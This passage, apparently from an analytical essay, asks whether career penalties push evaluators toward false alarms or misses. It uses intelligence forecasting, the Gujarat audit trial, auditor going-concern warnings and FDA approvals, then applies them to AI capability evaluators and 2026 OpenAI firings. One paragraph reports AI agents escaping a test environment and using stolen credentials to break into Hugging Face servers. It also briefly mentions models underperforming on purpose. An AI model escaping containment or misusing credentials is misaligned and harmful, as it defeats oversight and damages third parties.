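The case fits the cry-wolf account, but other explanations fit it too. Zeira's theory had just passed what looked like a hard test, so he had some reason to trust it more. His analysts had also held it before the spring alert and might have made the same mistake without the alert. Career penalties explain even less. The miss damaged Zeira's career far more than a second false alarm probably would have, yet he still didn't warn. A severe penalty for a miss has little effect on someone who feels sure that no attack is coming.

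After the war, Israeli reformers wanted more than one agency to produce national assessments, so that a single mistaken theory could not dominate. Chan doubted that competing agencies would solve the problems behind past surprises and thought they might make those problems worse. For example, leaders who hear conflicting assessments could choose the one that suits their plans.

The memory of 1973 may also have pushed some Israelis towards false alarms. When Sadat offered to come to Jerusalem in November 1977, the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the offer might be cover for another attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

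Analysts can also take the blame for leaders' mistakes. In the best-known intelligence failures, the people who received the intelligence often made the most serious errors. They interpreted the evidence in light of policies they had already chosen and had little time to reconsider. This helps to explain why failures recur after agencies reorganise. Grabo observes that senior officials know less detail than working analysts and so rely more on their existing beliefs. Even an accurate warning may have less effect than it should. American agencies predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and its likely timing, but according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, the policy response was weaker than the warning called for.

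### Blame for the last mistake

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe what happens when an agency is always blamed for its latest error. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, critics accused American intelligence agencies of failing to piece together the evidence they had. After the invasion of Iraq, critics accused them of reading too much into the evidence, because the weapons of mass destruction used to justify the war did not exist.

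Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle they call "accountability ping-pong". After missing a threat, an agency lowers its threshold for issuing a warning. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. To repair that reputation, it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely.

These shifts reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Tetlock and Mellers argue that better training and regular feedback could reduce both, without anyone having to change their mind about which is worse.

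They did not measure American agencies' cut-offs before and after either failure, and they describe their curves of agency performance as speculative. The Iraq estimate also had other causes. Still, if they are right, unequal penalties need not always push evaluators in the same direction, because the balance of penalties could change after each scandal, and the decision cut-off could change with it.

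Several biases keep the cycle going. Once people know that an attack happened, they exaggerate how predictable it was. They judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the reasoning behind it was sound. Political partisans ask for far more evidence when they dislike a conclusion than when they like it. Time pressure makes these biases worse.

An agency that expects blame for either error can also protect itself by being vague. In a typical example invented by Tetlock and Mellers, an analyst writes that China might eventually break up into regional fiefdoms, but only if its leaders manage their problems badly and the world economy stalls for a long time. Almost no outcome could prove the analyst wrong, and one reader could take "might" to mean a 20% chance while another takes it to mean 80%. Vague warnings leave officials guessing how seriously to take the threat and prevent the agency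 from learning how good its forecasts are.

### Separating the odds from the stakes

Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to estimate how likely an event is and leaders to decide how bad each kind of error would be. Analysts would give numerical estimates, and the agency would score their accuracy over many forecasts with a rule that treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of an attack is 10%. If she reports 10%, her expected score is 0.09. If she reports 60% because a miss would be terrible, her expected score is 0.34. The rule therefore gives her a reason to report what she believes.

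Leaders would then weigh how bad each kind of error would be. A leader who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act on the 10% estimate, while one who thinks they are equally bad should not. The two can argue about their values without disputing the estimate. Tetlock and Mellers mention an account in which Vice President Dick Cheney would not tolerate even a 1% chance of missing Iraqi weapons. Under their scheme, officials with that view could defend it to the public but could not press analysts to raise the estimate.

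Tetlock and Mellers expect both politicians and intelligence agencies to resist. Few politicians want to admit that they would accept any risk of missing a radioactive bomb in an American city, but zero tolerance, taken literally, would mean putting up with endless false alarms. An agency that scored its forecasts would expose its own mistakes and might turn out to be less accurate than a prediction market, so no agency has much reason to go first. To win over critics, Tetlock and Mellers suggest including them in the process. For example, people who see China as aggressive and people who see it as defensive would agree in advance on which events should make each side less confident.

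Scoring also requires many forecasts with known outcomes, since a single 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. This would be a serious obstacle for capability evaluators, who make few threshold calls and often never learn whether they were right.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Some intelligence units have kept records of forecasts that researchers could score. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside their division judged the outcomes. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political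 experts in an earlier study by Tetlock.

The analysts were also underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes calculated that raising forecasts of 75% to 90% and lowering forecasts of 25% to 10% would have improved calibration. Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy makers.

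Whether underconfidence causes misses or false alarms depends on how high a probability a leader needs before acting. If that level is 80%, it causes misses, because an underconfident analyst reports a true 90% chance of attack as 75%. If the level is 20%, it causes false alarms, because the analyst reports a true 10% chance as 25%. Leaders who mainly want to avoid misses act at low probabilities, so an underconfident analyst would tend to give them too many alarms.

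Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and to sceptical readers in government. That would explain why the analysts were most cautious on important questions. But Mandel and Barnes did not compare analysts who faced more scrutiny with those who faced less, and other habits of the profession could produce the same pattern. The analysts also made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, where people who only wanted to avoid blame might have put them.

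In a published reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) questioned whether the forecasts were hard enough to justify the comparison with other experts. About 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and the analysts got more than half of them almost perfectly right. Experts rated the difficulty of the questions only after the answers were known, which could have made the questions seem easier. A follow-up to the Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts expressed in words such as "likely". It again found good accuracy and underconfidence, and it found no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

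The reply also bears on which error is worse for an analyst. Tetlock and Mellers write that in the real world it is usually worse to underpredict a big event than to overpredict it. They say an analyst whose only error was to miss World War III should not expect public acclaim. This is their impression of how blame works when an event is too big to overlook, and they offer no data on careers.

### Answering for results or for method

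If blame distorts judgement, an employer might do better to judge people on whether they followed a sound method and ignore whether they turned out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers's research group tested this idea in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

The main experiment ran for ten months from August 2014 and involved 1,850 people, most of them highly educated volunteers. They forecast the answers to up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All took the same 90-minute forecasting course. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy alone, their method alone, or both equally. The researchers scored each person's method from their activity and from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.

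The researchers averaged the forecasts in each condition and scored them on a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

| What forecasters answered for | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and method | 0.30 |
| Method | 0.33 |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy increased their lead over those held accountable for method as the months passed. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller than those between the averages. A comparison group held accountable for nothing scored 0.41, but the researchers had not assigned its members at random, so some of that gap may reflect differences in the people themselves.

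Holding people accountable for their method made them more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from people accountable for method, compared with 8.2% of those from people accountable for accuracy. But when readers changed their forecasts, explanations from the two groups improved them by about the same amount. A manager who judges evaluators by how convincing their reports are may therefore not be choosing the most accurate evaluators.

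These results suggest that holding people accountable for outcomes can improve their judgement when the scoring treats false alarms and misses fairly. But nobody's job was at stake, and the forecasters regularly got clear feedback they could learn from. Capability evaluators rarely get such feedback, so their employers may have to judge them by their methods even if accuracy would be the better standard.

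### Do officials believe too many threats?

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a much larger study that seems to point away from the Canadian findings. Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials at four military colleges and intelligence schools. The officials came from more than forty countries, and about a quarter were civilians. Every official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

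The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer. A brief warning partly reduced the problem. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. According to Friedman, their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for those who hadn't read it.

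Friedman also found what he calls a bias towards false positives. He asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true, and others how likely its opposite was. For example, some were asked whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 pairs they added up to 110% on average, and 244 pairs came to more than 100%.

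This finding is compatible with the claim that officials warn too rarely, because a false positive in this study means believing any false statement, including a reassuring one. An official may overrate the chance of war when considering whether Egypt will attack, and the chance of peace when considering whether Egypt will stay at peace. An evaluator might likewise lean towards an alarm when asked whether a model has crossed a threshold, and towards an all-clear when asked whether it is still below, though Friedman didn't test this on AI evaluators. The average effect was about five percentage points for each wording, which would matter mainly in borderline cases.

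Friedman suggests that the bias may be one reason analysts exaggerate threats. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. He thinks the analysts' focus on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made the mistake more likely, and that analysts should weigh several explanations side by side.

But he also found that statements officials rated only 10% likely were true 32% of the time. If they misjudged threats in the same way, they would dismiss too many dangers, and a leader who meant to act on any threat more than 20% likely would miss some that deserved action. So the study offers some support for both worries, that officials may be too sure of the threats they believe in and too quick to dismiss the rest.

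Friedman presents the officials' survey answers as evidence about first intuitions, which people would normally develop further before advising a government. The Canadian forecasts had already been developed further and reviewed by a manager. Review and accountability might turn overconfidence into underconfidence, but the two studies can't show that they do, because their questions and participants also differed. Friedman cites two smaller studies of American intelligence forecasts. In one, early judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident and later ones improved. In the other, analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. None of this research establishes that national security officials as a group warn too rarely or too often.

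### How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

A warning analyst studies an enemy who hides his plans and can change them. An AI evaluator tests for a capability that the model either has or lacks at the time of the test, although the model may underperform on purpose. The evaluator can also repeat the test, change the tools or ask a second team to try, whereas analysts could not rerun October 1973 to see whether the attack would happen again. With better evidence, career penalties have less influence on the evaluator's judgment, but the developer usually controls how much time and access evaluators get.

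Some intelligence reformers asked for something close to a precautionary determination. Davis describes a 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld on the ballistic missile threat. Unless analysts could rule out that a hostile state would buy or steal missile technology and deploy weapons without much testing, the commission wanted them to consider what would follow if it did. Analysts would then have to warn officials about what could happen if their main assumptions were wrong.

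Intelligence analysts and AI evaluators differ most in how their mistakes become known. An invasion exposes a missed warning within hours and may lead to a public inquiry, whereas a missed AI capability may never be discovered. Accountability ping-pong happens only if both kinds of error become public. If people see only the delays that alarms cause, evaluators could face steady pressure against raising alarms, at least until a disaster reverses it.

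Intelligence analysts also don't work for the country they assess. Zeira's analysts were assessing Egypt, which could not dismiss them. Their own government had to pay for mobilising, which gave it a reason to dislike alarms, but it would also suffer if an attack caught it unprepared. An AI developer bears most of the losses from a delay caused by an alarm, while much of the harm from a miss could fall on people outside the company. The developer also employs the internal evaluators who decide whether to raise an alarm. Auditors are in a similar position because the companies whose accounts they check pay their fees.

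## What auditors, inspectors and drug regulators show about penalties

An auditor's findings are sometimes easy to check, so auditing is a good way to test whether penalties change judgements. The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how pollution auditors got work and how they were paid, then remeasured the pollution themselves.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

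Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to send a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

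Factories could shop for an auditor who would give them a good report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

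The researchers and the board ran a two-year trial at 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. From 2009, about half of the factories, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and usually leave a small profit.
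3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have clustered below the limit.

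Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished factories, which gave the dirtiest ones the most to lose from accurate reports. The board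 threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### What the trial cannot separate

Random assignment and central payment removed the penalty for a correct alarm, because a factory could no longer replace an auditor who reported bad news. Repeat readings and pay for accuracy added a penalty for a miss. Duflo and colleagues tested these two sets of changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed or whether either would have worked alone.

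Duflo and colleagues thought that the parts of the reform would work only in combination. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would get work even with occasional checks. An assigned auditor whose readings nobody checked could take a bribe on top of a higher fee.

There are some clues about the separate effects of accuracy pay, surprise checks and higher fees. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise check on one of their clients. Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain the results, since a firm that worked under both sets of rules could have spent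 the extra income on better audits under both.

Gujarat expanded the reforms in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee without choosing who audits them. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the legal blog Law and Other Things, points out that a government official's report overrides the auditor's if the two conflict, and that the rules don't require anyone to publish audit reports. People living near a factory might therefore never find out that an auditor had missed a violation.

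The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that incentives change what auditors report. It is weaker evidence that incentives change honest judgements, because many of the auditors seem to have made up their readings. To test honest judgement, a study would need a question on which careful professionals could disagree.

### Warnings that a company may fail

American law requires the auditor of a public company to consider every year whether there is "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business for another year. If there is, the auditor adds a warning, known as a going-concern opinion, to the audit report. For a long time the auditing rules did not define "substantial doubt", so auditors had to decide for themselves how much doubt called for a warning.

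A year after an audit, anyone can see whether the company went bankrupt. Researchers count a warning as a false alarm if the company survived, and a bankruptcy without a warning as a miss. This is a crude way to judge auditors, because an auditor who sees a 40% chance of failure may be right to warn investors, even though most such companies will survive and the warnings about them will count as false alarms.

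Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 18* (2001) notes that false alarms could damage auditors' reputations, while too few early warnings could bring more scrutiny from the public and legislators. An auditor who issues a warning may lose the client to another firm. The warning could also frighten lenders and help cause the failure it predicts.

*Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* examines whether auditors who warn that a company may fail are more likely to lose it as a client, and whether the warning itself makes failure more likely. It uses data from Belgium, where companies must hire an audit firm for three years, so a client's threat to leave is more believable in the third year. Earlier research had found that auditors were reluctant to give these warnings, and some researchers thought they feared losing clients. The results support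 the view that a warning raises that risk.

A company that switches auditors may also get a more pliable one. The American Accounting Association describes a study of companies that shopped around for a favourable audit opinion. Those that kept their auditor were no more likely than other companies to correct their published accounts later, but those that switched were more likely to. The study's explanation is that a new auditor has spent money on taking over the client and is easier to pressure until it has earned that money back.

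The main penalty for an auditor's miss is a lawsuit, but most bankruptcies don't lead to one. The Journal of Accountancy reports a study of 655 public companies that declared bankruptcy between 1972 and 1992, in which auditors were sued in slightly under 20% of cases. Lawsuits were more common when the company was large or had reported a profit in its last accounts, so auditors were most at risk when a failure was costly and surprising. The study wasn't limited to bankruptcies that auditors had missed, so the risk of a lawsuit after a miss could have been higher. Researchers have usually assumed that misses also damage an auditor's reputation, but Berglund (2020), who studied how investors and companies' audit committees respond to misses, questioned this.

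*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* examines what happens when the risk of a lawsuit changes. It begins with a model of an auditor who cares only about money. The auditor warns if the probability that the client will fail is above

A / (λW + A)

where A is the cost of a false alarm, W is what the auditor could lose in a lawsuit after a miss, and λ is the chance of that lawsuit. This is the same rule as for an evaluator weighing career penalties, with the penalty for a miss split into its size and its likelihood.

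Suppose a lawsuit would cost an auditor 20 times as much as a false alarm. If the chance of a lawsuit after a miss is 5%, the auditor warns only when the client is at least 50% likely to fail. Raising the chance of a lawsuit to 20% lowers the cut-off to 20%, and raising it to 50% lowers the cut-off to 9%. Each increase has less effect than the last, so auditors who already face a high risk of lawsuits should respond least to a further increase.

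The study tests this by comparing the regions covered by America's federal appeals courts. Earlier research found that in regions with more liberal judges, investors sue more often, judges dismiss fewer cases, and settlements are larger. For each region, the study calculates the chance that a randomly chosen panel of three judges would have a majority of Democratic appointees. It then looks at audits of companies in financial trouble.

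The four largest audit firms gave more warnings than smaller firms did where judges were less liberal. The gap was narrower where judges were more liberal, because smaller firms gave more warnings there while the big four hardly changed. The model predicts this if the big firms already expected to be sued. The smaller firms' false alarm rate rose too. But the two groups missed failures at similar rates whatever the legal risk, so there is no clear sign that the smaller firms' extra warnings caught more failures.

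These results suggest that professionals change their cut-off when the penalties change. The evidence is weaker than the Gujarat evidence because nobody assigned companies to regions at random, and liberal regions may differ in other ways. Comparisons of similar companies gave similar results, which strengthens the evidence. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* also cites research that linked tougher state liability laws to more going-concern warnings.

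Audit partners in Taiwan responded differently. After a public investor-protection body had sued them, they missed fewer failures, and their false alarm rate did not change significantly. If they had only lowered their cut-off for raising an alarm, their false alarms should have risen. They may instead have learned to audit better, in which case the penalty improved their evidence as well as influencing how they used it.

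### Drug approval

Drug regulation is the usual example of penalties that push evaluators toward false alarms. A regulator that approves a harmful drug has missed a danger, and one that holds back a good drug has raised a false alarm. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argue that its staff have much more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from holding back a good one. Patients injured by a drug can often be identified and may complain or sue, whereas patients who die waiting for one may never know it would have saved them.

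*The Death Toll of Delay* (2021) traces the FDA's caution back to thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused birth defects and deaths among babies in Europe. Political pressure also favoured caution. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. The Patriot Post (2011), a conservative opinion site, quotes him as saying that the message to FDA staff "could not be clearer". However, Schmidt headed an agency under criticism, and his remark does not show what happened to individual reviewers' careers.

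*Deadly Overcaution*, from CEI, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, asks how many people died waiting for each new drug that the FDA says will save lives. A common example is beta-blockers, a class of heart drug. In 1981 the FDA, which had been concerned about cancer in animals, approved the first beta-blocker for preventing repeat heart attacks and said it might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The Daily Signal, another opinion outlet, concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting.

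That figure equals about six years of the FDA's highest estimate. It is based on the assumptions that doctors would have prescribed the drug just as widely from the start and that the drug would have worked as well as hoped. The FDA also had a reason to wait, so the delay may have been reasonable even if it proved harmful.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that faster approval could cause hundreds of extra deaths and still be worthwhile if it saved thousands of people. This is the critics' main point, and it doesn't depend on an exact number of deaths. It shows that caution can do more harm than good, but not that the FDA has been too cautious, and some evidence suggests that it hasn't.

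ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* reports that the FDA has increasingly approved expensive drugs despite little-known or dangerous side effects and weak evidence of benefit. The agency approved the gout drug Uloric even though patients taking it had more heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in two of three trials. The manufacturer later reported that patients on Uloric were 34% more likely to die of heart disease than those on another gout drug. ProPublica also counts 887 deaths in adverse event reports for Nuplazid, another fast-tracked drug, but such reports don't establish that the drug caused the deaths.

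Free the People's *FDA Approval Process for New Drugs is a Death Sentence for Americans* argues for faster approval, but it cites research by Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim that linked faster approvals to more safety-related changes to drug labels later. Kesselheim considered the extra risk reasonable for promising drugs that treat serious illnesses. The page also says that in most years the FDA withdrew no drugs over safety or effectiveness. Label changes and withdrawals reflect only the harm from approvals, so they can't show whether the agency is too strict or too lenient overall.

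The pressures on regulators also change when the harm from delay becomes visible. During the Covid pandemic, the American Academy of Pediatrics urged the FDA to use a smaller trial and move faster. *The Death Toll of Delay* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote that "the invisible graveyard is invisible no more". Patients with cancer and other serious illnesses also press for faster access, and many know exactly which drug they are waiting for, unlike the unnamed heart patients in the beta-blocker example.

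Officials can still give more weight to visible harm than to harm that is harder to see. As the FDA's top vaccine regulator, Vinay Prasad set out stricter rules for approving vaccines and cited his team's conclusion that Covid vaccines had contributed to the deaths of at least 10 children. The forum post *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do* objects that he should have compared these deaths with the lives vaccines saved and the deaths of people who had to wait for vaccines.

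The drug case therefore gives good reason to expect too many alarms, but much weaker evidence that penalties cause them. Most of the claims of excessive caution here come from campaigners and commentators, and none of them measures the penalty an individual reviewer faces for a false alarm or a miss.

### What decides the direction of the bias

The cases differ mainly in who can punish an alarm and how quickly a miss comes to light.

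| Who makes the judgement | Who can punish an alarm | What exposes a miss | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old rules | The factory, by hiring someone else | Usually nothing | Too few alarms |
| Gujarat auditor, new rules | The factory has little power to | A repeat reading within weeks | Much smaller |
| Financial auditor | The client, by leaving | A bankruptcy within a year, sometimes a lawsuit | Depends on the risk of a lawsuit |
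| Drug regulator | Companies and patients who know about the delay | Injured patients, over months or years | Often said to be too many alarms, but disputed |

Who pays the evaluator matters, but who can choose and dismiss the evaluator may matter more. Under the old rules, a Gujarat factory could hire a different auditor after a bad report. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't pick another agency to approve its drug for the American market. In Gujarat's scaled-up system, factories still pay for audits, but software picks the auditor. This may remove much of the pressure on auditors, but the original trial did not test changing who pays separately from changing who picks.

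Penalties also depend on who sees each error. Injuries to patients make a harmful drug approval visible, but when an auditor falsely reports that a factory's water is clean, the neighbours can't tell from the report that it is dirty. If the people harmed by a miss don't know about it, they can't punish the evaluator, and the people harmed by an alarm may be the only ones to complain. When patients don't know that a delay in approving a drug has harmed them, the only complaints may come from people harmed by drugs that were approved.

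Finally, how soon an error is discovered matters. A repeat reading after ten days can affect an auditor's next payment, whereas a lawsuit may come years after the audit.

### How AI testing differs

The Gujarat reforms relied on a quantity that a second team could measure. Repeat tests of an AI model would expose misses more often than false alarms, so paying evaluators only to avoid exposed errors could push them to call every model dangerous. But some outside evaluators, like the Gujarat auditors, depend for money or access on the organisations they assess.

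A going-concern warning requires a judgement closer to deciding whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold, since "substantial doubt" about a company's survival is about as vague as "meaningful" help with a biological weapon. But the public can see within a year whether the company went bankrupt. A financial auditor's warning may even help cause the failure it warns of, whereas a correct alarm about an AI model can look false.

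A financial auditor also loses relatively little by giving a correct warning, because a client that goes bankrupt would have stopped paying anyway. An AI developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold will normally stay in business, and its managers can hold the delayed launch against the evaluator. An AI evaluator may therefore lose more than an auditor by giving a correct warning.

The harm at stake in drug regulation is the most similar to that in AI evaluation, but the FDA can refuse a drug, while outside AI evaluators usually only advise. Doctors can also report an injury along with the name of the drug, whereas an attacker who used AI may leave no sign of which model helped. Misses could be easier to discover for some threats than for others. Users can quickly demonstrate a hacking ability that evaluators missed, so those evaluators would be closer to the position critics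 describe at the FDA. Help with a biological weapon is much harder to demonstrate safely, so evaluators who missed it might be as unlikely to be found out as the Gujarat auditors were under the old rules.

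## What evaluators inside AI companies stand to lose

A Gujarat factory could only penalize an auditor by hiring a different one next time. An AI developer pays its internal evaluators' salaries, decides what they work on and can fire them. But the argument from unequal penalties also depends on how companies use this power, because its second premise is that evaluators are penalized more for false alarms than for misses.

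### What an employer can take away

Dismissal is the most visible career penalty, but a company can also move an evaluator to other work, break up her team, or keep her in her job and stop asking for her opinion before a launch. At OpenAI, she could lose her seat on the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's 2025 policy described the group without naming its members, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, so outsiders might not notice if someone left after an unpopular assessment.

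Technology companies usually pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, and those who leave early forfeit some of them. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI's commercial prospects were likely to make its employees' equity worth millions of dollars. Shares could also influence an evaluator even if nobody threatens her, because a delayed launch might reduce their value. But a scandal after a miss might reduce it much more, so owning shares doesn't always give her a reason to declare a model safe.

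Evaluators also have few other employers to choose from. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in August 2024 for Anthropic and moved six months later to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, joined the same start-up. A bad reputation is hard to escape in such a small industry, but someone whom rivals respect can find another job quickly. A junior tester with no public record probably risks more than Schulman did.

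### Three reasons for a penalty

Public disputes often mix up three things a company might punish. The first is a wrong call, meaning a false alarm or a miss. The second is an unwelcome call, meaning a warning that leaders dislike whether or not it is correct. The third is disclosure, which here covers any complaint about how someone handled or shared information.

One case can involve all three. Suppose an evaluator judges that a model is over a threshold, her managers overrule her, and she sends the test results to an outside expert. If the company then fires her, it will probably cite the leak. Her colleagues may suspect that the real reason was her warning, but neither explanation would be evidence of whether she was right about the model.

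### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

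On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired both men and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that day, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*).

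On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Each also posted a separate account of the reason OpenAI had given.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The letter's defence of him is that nobody had run such an investigation before and OpenAI was still working out its rules.

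Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning and spot bad behaviour. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

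Wang, whose case did not involve outside groups, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She said the executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied being the source for a September 1 article in The Information, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's latest Astra model was harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work.

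OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct in its reply to Forlini, but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader had already written to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

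Both sides agree that OpenAI gave disclosure as its reason, but disagree about whether it was the real one. Balesni called it a pretext and said the company had punished the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also fires people who break the same rules but haven't criticised it, which would be the best test. The timing doesn't help much either, because the Hugging Face investigation gave the researchers both reasons to clash with leaders and many chances to mishandle sensitive information.

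Some evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI fires people simply for wanting more caution. In July, 394 of its employees signed a petition in favour of "pacing", Wang's term for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. If OpenAI dismissed people for holding this view, it would have had to dismiss hundreds. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to warn about a model that is due to launch next week.

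None of the accounts of the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni mentions a judgment about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The three worked mainly on alignment and monitoring, so their dismissals are at most indirect evidence about capability evaluators. The dismissals could still change how those evaluators behave. Korbak and colleagues argued that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, unclear rules may lead their former colleagues to expect penalties more often than the company would impose them. The simplest way for evaluators to protect themselves is to talk less to outsiders, but they would then lose advice that could correct both false alarms and misses.

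### The Preparedness team since 2024

OpenAI's Preparedness team has done work much closer to judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company created the team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models and appointed Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, to lead it. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change, a few days before US senators wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person there in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

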